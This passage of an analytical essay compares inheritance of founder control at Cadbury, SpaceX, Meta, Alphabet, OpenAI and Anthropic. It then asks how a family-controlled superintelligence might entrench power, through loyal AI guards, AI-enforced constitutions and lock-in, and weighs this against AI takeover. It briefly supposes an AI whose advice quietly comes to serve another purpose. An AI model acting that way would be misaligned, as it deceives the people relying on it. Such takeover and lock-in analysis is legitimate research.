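The first claim is easier to believe than the second. A descendant who doesn't share the founders' religion could still apply a principle such as fairness. For the second claim, the summary gives no example of a decision that Kraft made differently because of Cadbury's values.

One of the researchers, Matthew Cadbury, is Adrian's son and worked for the company for 11 years. His involvement gave the team unusual access to relatives and family papers, but also a reason to see the family's legacy favourably. An earlier conference paper co-written by a family member, *Having the Family's Cake and Eating It* (2019), lists seven interviewees, all Cadburys by birth or marriage. It concludes that the family's informal influence ended when Dominic left in 2000. Values could outlast that influence,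 but the paper credits the two brothers personally with sustaining the company's distinctive practices, which suggests those practices needed someone in charge who believed in them.

### What happened after the sale

Kraft's conduct offers a partial test. In September 2009, while considering a bid for Cadbury, Kraft said it believed it could keep the company's Somerdale factory in south-west England open. After buying Cadbury, it announced that it would close the factory, with the loss of 400 jobs, and move production to Poland. According to the BBC's *Kraft criticised over Cadbury factory pledge*, the Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, censured Kraft for making such a firm statement without being certain of the facts. The panel accepted that Kraft had made the statement in good faith, and Kraft insisted that it had never made a promise.

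But Just Food reports that Cadbury itself had announced in 2007, before Kraft bought it, that it would close Somerdale and move production to Poland to cut costs. The last family chairman had left seven years earlier. The closure is therefore poor evidence that the sale destroyed Cadbury's values, but it does show that those values had not protected the factory even before the sale.

Closing a factory does not violate any of the values Suddaby and colleagues identified, which were goodness, equality, meritocracy and communal cooperation. But values this broad are compatible with most of what a company might do, so a founder could learn little from their survival about how the company will behave.

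A parliamentary committee called Kraft's handling of the closure irresponsible and unwise, and obtained more specific commitments. Kraft agreed to close no more British plants and make no more compulsory redundancies among manufacturing workers for two years (UK Parliament: *MPs demand close monitoring of Kraft's undertakings*, 2010). It also agreed to keep making Dairy Milk, Cadbury's best-known chocolate bar, in Britain and to support Cadbury's use of Fairtrade cocoa.

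A year later, in UK Parliament's *MPs publish report entitled "Is Kraft working for Cadbury?"* (2011), the committee's chairman regretted job losses at Cadbury's headquarters and the transfer of strategic brand management to Zurich, but welcomed new research staff and investment in the factories. Even these improvements are hard to attribute to inviolable values, because Kraft made its commitments to politicians who were threatening to watch it closely, and the main commitments on jobs expired after two years. A company with no attachment to Quaker principles might have done the same.

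### Were they the founders' values?

Judging whether a family firm's values survived requires knowing what they were at the start. The historian Michael Rowlinson argues in *Kraft takeover of Cadbury* that the company's heritage, though not pure myth, has been "carefully moulded over time". Some of its welfare measures came from American companies, including one that a younger member of the Cadbury family visited in 1901. Its works councils, which gave staff a say from 1918, largely followed a model the government was promoting. Cadbury and other Quaker firms later encouraged people to associate such policies with the Quaker faith.

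*Source criticism, corporate history and corporate social responsibility* (Rowlinson, Hassard and Smith, 2015) describes how British Quakers moved from a stern evangelical religion to a more liberal one in the late nineteenth century. The Cadburys' welfare policies owed much to the newer outlook. Some of what looks like loyalty to the founders may therefore be a later generation's beliefs, which the company then attributed to the founders.

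The Cadbury family's conduct did not always match its reputation. In 1901, when Quaker Cadburys still ran the firm, the board received confirmation that cocoa estates in São Tomé, a Portuguese island colony that supplied more than half of the firm's cocoa, were using slave labour. The firm investigated and pressed for reform, but kept buying the cocoa until 1909. In 1915 Edward Cadbury, a director and son of the chairman, published an article against scientific management. But Rowlinson and colleagues point to board papers suggesting that the firm had already adopted important parts of it, and had hired American consultants to revise the rates it paid for each piece of work. Anyone who relied on Edward's article would have misjudged how the company treated its workers.

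### One Cadbury among hundreds of Quaker firms

Suddaby and colleagues call Cadbury an "extreme case". Kavanagh and Brigham (2018), in *The Quakers and the Joint Stock Company*, argue that most well-known Quaker companies lost their distinctive character during the twentieth century, as Quaker families gradually lost ownership and control. They trace this to many families' decision in the late nineteenth century to turn their partnerships into companies whose shares outsiders could eventually buy. Cadbury made the same change in 1899.

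Quaker ownership had never guaranteed good treatment of workers. Conditions at the match manufacturer Bryant and May, also a Quaker firm, were so bad that employees went on strike in 1888.

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. If Cadbury's values did outlast the family, a founder's values need not disappear when the last heir leaves. Cases can also reveal processes that surveys miss, such as an heir adopting a principle in reaction to a parent. But they cannot show how often these things happen. The organisers of a 1918 conference for Quaker employers invited 375 firms that they believed had more than 50 workers each. Even if one of those firms kept its values, we could infer almost nothing from it about the other 374.

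Studying a success like Cadbury cannot by itself show what caused it. Suddaby and colleagues advise families to express their values in secular terms and apply a moral test to important decisions. Many of the Quaker firms that lost their character may have done both. Unless researchers study those firms as closely as Cadbury, founders cannot know whether following this advice improves the chances that their values will last.

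## Who would inherit control of today's AI companies

The Cadburys sold nearly all their shares in 1969, so later generations had few votes to inherit. Founders still control several leading AI companies, and the charters of two of them, SpaceX and Meta, let relatives inherit that control.

### What Altman recalled about Musk's children

In 2017, OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company to fund their research, and Elon Musk, their biggest donor, wanted to control it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died. Altman recalled Musk answering that he hadn't thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

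Altman was describing a conversation from nine years earlier, and Musk was suing him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, published in January 2026, had already described Musk "talking about his children controlling AGI", so Altman did not invent the story for the trial. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. But both accounts come from Musk's opponents. Musk's lawyer questioned Altman's honesty, and former OpenAI directors testified that they had dismissed Altman in 2023 partly over concerns about his candour.

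When Musk testified about the 2017 talks, he spoke about his stake, which he thought should reflect how much he had given. Altman told the jury that Musk had said he needed full control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so.

According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict therefore didn't settle what Musk had said. Even if Altman remembers correctly, Musk was thinking aloud about a company he never controlled. The charter of a company he does control is better evidence of what his children could inherit.

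### What SpaceX's charter allows

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* reported in May that Musk had 85.1% of the votes. According to The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026), he still had over 85% at the end of June, and owned 48.4% of the shares, counting his options and restricted stock. SpaceX then paid $60 billion in shares for Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and this reduced his share of the votes by less than one percentage point.

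Commentators disagreed about whether Musk's heirs could keep his extra votes in SpaceX. *Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document*, by Amuse on X, called the votes "personal to Musk". *Reading SpaceX's S-1* interpreted the same filing as letting them pass "from one generation to the next".

SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, the charter it filed in June, supports the second reading:

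1. A Class B share turns into a Class A share if its holder transfers it, unless the charter permits the transfer.
2. The charter permits transfers to a spouse, former spouse, parent, grandparent, descendant, sibling or sibling's descendant, and to trusts and companies set up for them.
3. A relative who receives the shares gains the same right to pass them on to his or her own relatives.
4. Neither a holder's death nor the passage of time converts the shares.

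Musk could therefore leave his shares to a daughter, and she could leave them to her son, with each share keeping its ten votes both times. The votes could also pass outside Musk's bloodline, since the daughter could leave the shares to her husband, and he could leave them to his own nephew. Relatives adopted at any age also count, so Musk could adopt an adult manager as his heir, as Japanese business families have done.

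The charter doesn't mention executors, who manage a dead person's property until the heirs receive it, and its definition of a transfer includes involuntary ones. If Musk died holding shares in his own name, someone might therefore argue that passing them to an unrelated executor converted them. He could avoid this by putting the shares in a trust while alive. The board can also approve other estate-planning transfers in advance.

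Musk could also leave his votes to a trust run by professional trustees for a purpose he had defined. If he cared more about a mission than about his family, this might preserve his priorities better than choosing an heir. The trustees would still have to decide what the purpose required in situations he had not foreseen. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) points out that the prospectus does not name the heirs or trustees who would take over, so investors cannot judge them.

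### What the heirs would control

Class B holders elect at least 51% of SpaceX's board for as long as any Class B shares exist. A family could therefore sell nearly all its stock and still choose most of the directors, as long as it kept most of the remaining Class B shares. Like the Bronfmans in Canada, it would then bear little of the financial losses from its own bad decisions.

Musk's heirs would not inherit his job protection, because the charter grants it to him by name. He is chairman and chief executive for as long as he is willing, and only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him. But heirs with most of those votes could elect directors who would appoint one of them as chief executive.

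If Musk divided the shares among several children, they would have to agree with one another to use their majority. If some of them then sold their shares, the others could gain power. Suppose Marta Velde's pump company had 100 ten-vote shares, split equally between Jonas and Ines, and 100 one-vote shares held by the public. Jonas and Ines would each have 500 of the 1,100 votes, or 45%. If Ines sold her 50 shares to outsiders, those shares would drop to one vote each. Jonas would then have 500 of 650 votes, or 77%, without buying any shares.

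### Founders' shares at Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through ten-vote shares. Facebook's *Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2012) lets relatives and family trusts receive these shares and pass them on with their extra votes. It also lets an executor hold them, a point SpaceX's charter leaves uncertain. When Facebook became Meta in 2021, only the company's name changed in the charter, according to H2O's *Amended & Restated Certificate of Incorporation of Meta Platforms, Inc*.

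Facebook's definition of family is narrower than SpaceX's because it includes adopted descendants only if they were adopted as children. Under Facebook's charter, a child who inherits Zuckerberg's shares keeps the extra votes, but a charity that receives shares directly from him must agree to give up the extra votes when he dies.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has the opposite rule. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have about 53% of the votes. Under Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022), a founder's ten-vote shares become one-vote shares when he dies. He can delay this by up to nine months by arranging for the other founder to vote the shares. If both die at once, a trustee they chose and the board approved can vote the shares for the same period. Putting the shares in a family trust doesn't avoid the rule.

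If all of Page and Brin's votes come from ten-vote shares, conversion would cut their share of the vote from 53% to about 10%. Their heirs would be rich and might be influential, but they could not outvote everyone else. The same rule at SpaceX would leave Musk's heirs in a stronger position, because he owns a large part of the company.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the company that develops and sells the AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, testified that his only stake in OpenAI was an indirect one through an investment firm. If he died, his heirs might inherit some money, but they would have no claim to his job or to the foundation's power over the company. The foundation's directors could still appoint a founder's relative, as any board could.

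Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the original design gave them the power to appoint a growing share of the company's board, eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors, so a trustee's children do not inherit the seat.

These arrangements prevent a family from inheriting control, but a group that picks its own successors can still gradually change its priorities, and outsiders may lack the votes to stop it.

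| Company | Who holds control | What a founder's death triggers | Can heirs keep the extra votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk, with over 85% of votes | No automatic loss of votes | Yes, and pass them on |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No automatic loss of votes | Yes, and pass them on |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about 53% of votes | Ten-vote shares become one-vote shares, after up to nine months | No |
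| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | No change in the foundation's control | No founder's votes control the company |
| Anthropic (2023 design) | A board, with trustees gaining power to appoint a majority | No change in the trustees' power | Heirs cannot inherit trustees' seats |

### The case for founder control

A founder with enough votes can pursue a project that takes fifteen years to pay off without fearing that impatient shareholders will remove him. Page made a similar argument when Google listed its shares in 2004. Voting control could also let an AI founder delay a profitable product he thought was dangerous. Investors who admire Musk may reasonably want him to set strategy alone, and Villalonga and Amit found high valuations for founder-run firms, which gives that view some support.

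Bebchuk and Kastiel object that even a brilliant founder may favour himself over other shareholders, neglect the company for other projects or decline with age. They ask whether investors can be sure that Musk, who was 54 when SpaceX listed, will still be the right leader at 74 or 84.

The case for founder control depends mostly on the founder's own talent and judgement, which an heir may not share. Alphabet's charter shows that a company can give founders extra votes for life without letting their children inherit them. The best argument for letting heirs inherit the votes is probably that founders may plan further ahead if they expect their children to take over, as Japanese small-business owners seemed to do. But someone who already controls one of the world's most valuable companies probably doesn't need that incentive.

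### What investors pay for permanent control

Some companies limit founder control with a sunset clause, which ends the founder's extra votes after a set number of years or a particular event. Morningstar reports that the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, recommends a limit of seven years. The council asked SpaceX for a time limit before the company listed, but its charter has none.

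In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, criticised permanent dual-class shares, which give some shareholders extra votes indefinitely, as "corporate royalty". He compared companies that had such shares with dual-class companies that had sunset clauses, which end the extra votes. Seven or more years after listing, investors valued the companies with permanent extra votes considerably less highly than those with sunset clauses.

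Later research by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste also found that dual-class companies started out with higher valuations than comparable companies with one class of shares, but that the advantage faded as they grew older. This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's 2017 argument, as described in The National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026), that a founder's special knowledge becomes less valuable over time, while the drawbacks of being unable to remove him grow.

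These comparisons can't show that permanent votes caused the lower valuations. Founders who accept a sunset clause may also treat shareholders better in other ways. Many of the founders in such samples are still in charge after seven years, so the results are better evidence about ageing founders than about heirs. In Villalonga and Amit's data, heir-run firms had about the same average valuation with extra family votes as without them. Valuations reflect what shareholders expect to earn, which may have little to do with whether an heir would use a powerful AI as the founder intended.

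### From votes to what an AI does

An heir with most of SpaceX's votes could choose most of its directors. The directors appoint the chief executive, who directs the people who train and run the company's AI. The law or the people involved could obstruct the heir at each step.

SpaceX's shareholders have unusually little power to go to court. They must take claims under federal securities law to private arbitration. They also need at least 3% of the shares to sue directors on the company's behalf, according to *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (Tully, 2026). The National Law Review values such a stake at more than $53 billion when SpaceX listed. But these limits apply only to shareholders, so a government could still prosecute the company and someone harmed by its AI could still sue.

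A lawyer for OpenAI's foundation told a jury that two state attorneys general oversee how the foundation uses its assets.

Employees can also restrain whoever controls a company, although they may not use that power wisely. When OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, staff protested and he returned five days later. Staff might similarly resist an heir they distrusted, but they might also help one they liked escape a board's supervision.

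Employees have less influence over someone who can leave and start another company. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified that he told Musk at a staff meeting in 2018 that racing to build AGI seemed unsafe. Musk called him a jackass and left OpenAI, then founded xAI five years later. Musk still had to hire engineers willing to work for him, as an heir would today, but that restraint would weaken if AI could do the engineers' work.

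## How far the findings apply to a family-controlled AI system

Findings about family firms apply to a powerful AI only if their causes would also be present. Suppose Marta Velde's company had built a superintelligence instead of pumps, and she will leave control of it to Jonas or Ines. Suppose also that the AI reliably does what its controller tells it, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described AGI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and *All Watched Over* (2026) asks whether the company or the AI itself would rule that country. If the AI did, it would hardly matter which child inherited the shares.

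### Ability

When heirs' firms fell behind, the most likely reason in most cases was how the heirs managed them. If an AI orders the stock, plans deliveries and negotiates with suppliers, Jonas can't do those jobs badly. So the finding of lower operating profit, the harm researchers have measured best, probably applies least to a family-controlled AI.

Jonas would still set the goals and decide when to overrule the AI's advice. Suppose he disagrees with that advice on 20 important decisions a year, all about how to achieve his own aims, and the advice is right on 19 of them. If he always defers, he makes one mistake a year. If he overrules the AI in half of these cases and can't tell when it is wrong, he should expect about ten. Deferring takes less skill than running a factory, but he has to accept that the AI's judgment is better than his. Deferring also doesn't help him decide what to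 aim for, such as whether village clinics should pay full price.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson expects human rulers to make more disastrous mistakes than a very capable AI would, for example in handling threats. He adds that a human who followed an AI's advice could do equally well. The risk of such mistakes under an heir therefore depends largely on whether the heir would follow that advice.

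The company evidence gives some reason to doubt that heirs would follow an AI's advice. Heirs' firms were slower to adopt better management practices, and Norwegian heirs who had been inside the family firm before taking over did worse than those who came from outside. If habit explains this, heirs may ignore an AI's good advice too. But Scur and Lemos's other explanation is that heirs avoid monitoring workers because of old promises, which would give Jonas no reason to reject advice about how many spare parts to keep. Some families might also consult an AI but insist on making the final decisions themselves. The olive mill owners of Jaén showed a similar preference when they accepted a greater risk of failure to stay independent.

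Ability would also matter if the AI were not quite as obedient as it seemed. A founder who helped build it may know where it tends to go wrong, but an heir who has only used it might not notice if its advice began to serve some other purpose. Always deferring to it would then be the worst policy.

If the AI can be trusted, though, a family needs less managerial talent from its heirs, so choosing one would be easier. Marta would no longer need a child who is both a gifted manager and faithful to her promises. She could pick the most generous of the three, even if that child could not run a workshop.

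### Discipline

The firms in these studies had competitors, lenders, and workers who could resign, and courts could hold them to their contracts. These checks limit what heirs do, whatever their intentions, because an heir who ignored all of them would lose money and eventually the company.

Suppose a pump costs €1,000 to make. Jonas would sell it to the clinics for €1,000, and Ines would like to charge €3,000. If a rival sells a similar pump for €1,200, Ines can't charge much more than that, so the clinics pay about €200 more under her than under Jonas. Without the rival, the difference is €2,000, ten times as much, even though Jonas and Ines each want the same things as before. Someone with data only from the case with the rival would conclude that it hardly matters who inherits.

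Company data may understate how much heirs' values matter. For example, there is evidence that heirs protect jobs, but workers' bargaining power gives even a selfish heir reasons to keep a promise to them. If AI did the work, workers would lose that power, and only an heir who cared about the promise would keep it.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), describe how AI could also remove checks on governments. Coups often succeed because soldiers or security forces join them or stand aside. A ruler whose army consisted of loyal AI systems would not face that danger. Pressure from abroad could also disappear if one power dominated the world. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

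Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what advanced AI could make possible, and no AI company is close to it yet. An heir to SpaceX or Meta would still need engineers, customers and the tolerance of governments. Evidence from family firms is a reasonable guide to such a company, but it becomes a worse one as the company needs other people less.

Rulers without checks may also make worse decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes a dictator safer now but gives him more to lose later. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty than competence, and bad decisions and repression reinforce each other. An AI adviser could be both loyal and competent, which would remove that part of the problem. But in the examples behind the model, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, better-informed subordinates also couldn't stop the decision. Jonas's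 AI might warn him that an order was a terrible mistake and then carry it out.

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a similar worry about moral mistakes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). People often improve their moral views because others argue with them and expect an answer, but a dictator never has to listen to them.

On the other hand, secure power might make some people behave better. Davidson points out that ruthless people often mistreat others because it is useful to them, and someone who already leads the world and has everything they want has less to gain from it. Generosity would also cost them very little. Keeping Marta's old factory open might take €2 million out of a yearly profit of €14 million, but an heir with a thousand times that income would barely notice the loss. So an heir who cared only slightly about other people might still treat them well.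 But an heir could be cruel just as easily, and one with a mild dislike of some group could do it enormous harm.

### Values

Children resemble their parents because of genes, upbringing and shared culture, which would also shape the children of a family that controlled an AI. The survey findings should therefore apply more directly than the findings about profits. They suggest that Marta's children would be only somewhat more likely than strangers to share her priorities, and that little of the resemblance would be left after three handovers.

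Children might resemble their parents less in a family that controls a powerful AI than in the ordinary families that the surveys covered. In Bisin and Verdier's model, outside influence helps parents pass on widely held values, and a child who grows up behind guards, among staff who never disagree, gets less of that influence. The Austrian business families reworked their values by arguing over decisions they had to settle because they ran the firm together. An adult heir with sole control of an obedient AI would not need anyone's agreement, so would have fewer of these arguments.

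An AI could, however, keep a much fuller record of what the founder wanted. Finnveden and colleagues note that nobody can work out what the Bible's authors would have thought about new technologies, because they did not write down enough of their views. An AI that had spent years questioning Marta could give informed answers about cases she never considered. If the government began buying pumps for the clinics, Jonas could ask whom his mother would have wanted to help instead. He could still ignore the answer, but if Marta had given the AI the authority to refuse him, he would not fully control it.

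A founder may also have to choose between an heir who thinks as she does and one who judges independently. In a firm, an heir's independence can benefit the business, as it may have done with the Norwegian heirs who had worked elsewhere. A capable AI can supply new methods itself, so a founder who controls one has less commercial reason to choose an independent heir. She has more moral reason to do so, however, because the heir may be the only person able to correct something she got wrong.

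Whether it is safer for an heir to copy the founder's aims or form their own depends on how much one trusts the founder. Suppose an independent heir turns out decent 80% of the time after a decent founder and 40% of the time after a bad one. If the founder has a 90% chance of being decent, an heir who copies the founder exactly has the same 90% chance, while an independent heir has a 76% chance (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4). If the founder has only a 50% chance, an independent heir has a 60% chance. With these numbers, the heir who copies is the better choice only if the founder's chance is above about 67%.

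Attachment to control is the value most likely to survive in a dynasty. Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue in *On the Prospects of Longtermism* that concern for the far future is unlikely to become permanent while people favour themselves and those close to them. A dynasty is an especially strong case of favouring one's relatives.

A founder may also know less about an heir's values than she thinks. *Successor's Dillemma* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2015) argues that authoritarian leaders name a successor only when they can remove him, and that successors who act aggressively are less likely to reach office. A founder with an obedient AI could remove an heir at any time, so she could safely name one early and spend decades preparing him, but he could use that time to get better at hiding his disagreements with her.

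### Number of handovers

Family firms change hands about once a generation because people age and die. Finnveden and colleagues list succession as one reason past regimes have been unstable, since each new leader may want something different. They argue that succession need not continue. Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems do not age. People could also store copies of an AI in many places, so that no accident or assassin could destroy it.

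The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites Nikita Khrushchev's reversal of Stalin's policies as an example of this pattern. Finnveden and colleagues report that Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. He concludes that the most dangerous technology would be anything that "helps solve the problem of succession".

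According to John Alcorn's summary in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan thinks these regimes could have lasted much longer if their later rulers had been as ruthless as the founders.

China fits this explanation less well. The historian Joseph Torigian, in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), says that after the Cultural Revolution the Communist Party broadly agreed on the need for drastic change, as did Hua Guofeng, the successor Mao had named. Mao's death seems to have mattered, whoever came next, because it removed an obstacle to change that many officials already wanted. If a family ruled through an AI, there might be no officials whose wishes counted.

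*When Dictators Die* (2016) argues that the deaths of the 11 dictators then aged 69 or older, out of 55 worldwide, would probably leave their systems in place. This view is also less hopeful than Caplan's, but both can be true, because the Chinese Communist Party stayed in power after Mao died and still changed its policies. A dynasty could likewise keep control while its priorities changed.

### Would longer lives matter?

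Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, estimated how much longer dictators would rule if they did not age. He described the result to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He used databases of political leaders to model how a ruler's chance of losing power changes with age, then removed the effect of ageing. The average dictator would rule for only four years longer than the current average of about 12. Relatively few dictators die of natural causes while in power, because most lose power to rivals in their own circle. Caplan, by contrast, had estimated an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

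An average increase of four years doesn't rule out a few very long reigns. If ending ageing made no difference to 98 dictators out of 100 and gave the other two an extra 200 years each in power, the average reign would rise by four years.

Sandberg's figure also holds only if rivals remain as dangerous as before. If the risk of losing power is constant, an average reign of 16 years without ageing implies a risk of about 6% a year. If loyal AI guards cut that risk by nine-tenths, the average reign would be about 160 years. Ageing makes little difference to rulers whose colleagues are likely to depose them, but it is the main limit on rulers nobody can remove. A founder whose shares carry most of a company's votes is more like a ruler nobody can remove, so four years is probably too low an estimate for them.

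The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to Nyrup, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. This is possibly because dictators are living longer or have found better ways of holding on to power. A state whose rulers serve for life can still get regular turnover by choosing old ones. *Alternation through Death* notes that the doges of Venice took office at 68 on average, compared with 33 for European kings. A family that appoints its founder's children can't easily choose old rulers, and choosing them would no longer ensure turnover for anybody if people stopped aging.

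### Control without succession

A founder might not need to live longer to keep her wishes in force. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the AI the means to enforce it, for example by making all police and military robots obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
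4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that AIs which have changed through learning still have the goals they started with.

He compares the last step to having the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. If Marta did this with her promises, Jonas and Ines would inherit her wealth without her power to decide, and neither could ever close the old factory.

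Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years, but they are more confident that people could store its goals accurately than that the goals would stay fixed. An AI may hold its values as a messy mix of habits and intuitions, as people do, and new experiences could then change them. To counter this, they suggest resetting the AI often or letting many copies with different experiences vote.

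MacAskill expects that sufficiently advanced technology would probably let people choose the preferences of their biological children. A founder could then make her heirs agree with her, and the survey finding that children's values only weakly resemble their parents' would no longer apply.

A founder also wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for rulers who can expect to hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. A founder in her fifties would only have to stay in charge until the next method arrived.

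The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier version of this argument, he says that immortality alone is far from enough to make values stable. Even without a handover, a founder who lived for 300 years could come to want very different things from what she wanted at fifty.

| Finding in family firms | What produced it | Would the cause be present? | What follows for a family-controlled AI |
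|---|---|---|---|
| Profits are often lower under heirs | Mainly how the heir managed | Mostly not, if the AI manages | An heir's lack of skill does less damage, except in setting goals and overruling advice |
| Heirs adopt better practices slowly | Habit, lack of skill or promises to workers | Habit would; promises to workers matter less | Heirs may delegate badly |
| Heirs protect jobs | A long horizon, lower wages and workers' bargaining power | Hardly, once AI does the work | Good treatment depends on what the heir wants |
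| Children's values are only a little like their parents' | Genes, upbringing and shared culture | Yes, unless parents can choose their children's values | The founder's values say little about later heirs |
| Families rework values by arguing | Relatives who have to run a firm together | Less, if one heir has sole control | Values may still change, but with less correction from others |
| Control passes on about once a generation | Ageing and death | Possibly not | The founder's own values could last, good or bad |

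### An heir or an unaligned AI

Some people would accept a dynasty because they fear an unaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend. They point out that an heir is still human, however far the heir drifts from the founder's values. Davidson accepts that human values vary within a fairly familiar range, whereas an AI could care about something that seems meaningless to people.

Drift might also correct for a bad founder, because the children of an exceptionally ruthless person tend to be less ruthless, through regression to the mean. MacAskill calls death a "natural brake" on the persistence of values, and suggests that moral progress may partly depend on new generations replacing old ones. Generational change could not correct the values of an unaligned AI that never aged.

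The opposing argument is that a founder's good intentions give little assurance about a great-grandchild born eighty years later, who will have grown up with unchecked power within reach. This person's values will be human, but that is not very reassuring because Stalin's were too.

Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he presents this as a rough note. People sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge, and he thinks an AI is less likely to do so. Developers also reward AIs for kindness more consistently than evolution or society rewards people. He admits that this could change as developers train AIs more on automated tasks, such as writing software, where only success counts. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and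 concluded that a human takeover was probably better on average.

Davidson's argument that a human usurper would be worse than an AI fits founders better than heirs. He expects people who seize power to be more callous and manipulative than most. An heir doesn't have to seize power, so that reason for pessimism is weaker unless siblings fight over the succession.

Much of the disagreement over whether a family-controlled AI would be better than an unaligned one depends on what the unaligned AI would do. If it would kill everyone, almost any heir would be better, and it hardly matters how far the family's values drift. If it would keep much of the kindness its developers tried to give it, a cruel heir could easily be worse. Evidence from family firms can't help settle what an unaligned AI would do.

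The direction of drift also matters, and the evidence from family firms helps a little in judging it. In the earlier example, independent heirs were decent 80% of the time after a decent ruler and 40% after a bad one. Suppose that growing up with unchecked power lowers both figures by 30 percentage points, to 50% and 10%. The table shows the chance that the third heir is decent.

| | Founder with a 90% chance of being decent | Founder with a 50% chance | After many handovers |
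|---|---|---|---|
| Power does not corrupt heirs | 68% | 66% | 67% |
| Power corrupts heirs | 21% | 19% | 17% |

In both rows, the founder's character has almost no effect by the third handover. The outcome then depends mainly on whether power corrupts the people who inherit it. People who believe that drift corrects bad founders assume something like the first row, and those who fear the great-grandchild assume something like the second. Surveys can't show which row is right. They measure how much the children of good and bad parents differ, which is 40 points in both rows, and none has covered children who grew up expecting to control a superintelligence.

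Drift can correct a bad ruler only if that ruler hasn't made their wishes permanent. Each handover may replace a bad ruler, but it also risks bringing in one who can never be replaced. If each new heir has a 5% chance of being cruel and using the AI to fix their rule in place, the chance that at least one has done so is 14% after three handovers and 40% after ten.

A founder could avoid that risk by making her own values permanent first, but then nobody could correct her mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which an institution accepts changes only from sources it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Marta could have the AI stop anyone in the family from making their control permanent and leave everything else open to change. To do that, she would have to give up some of her own power while she was still in charge.
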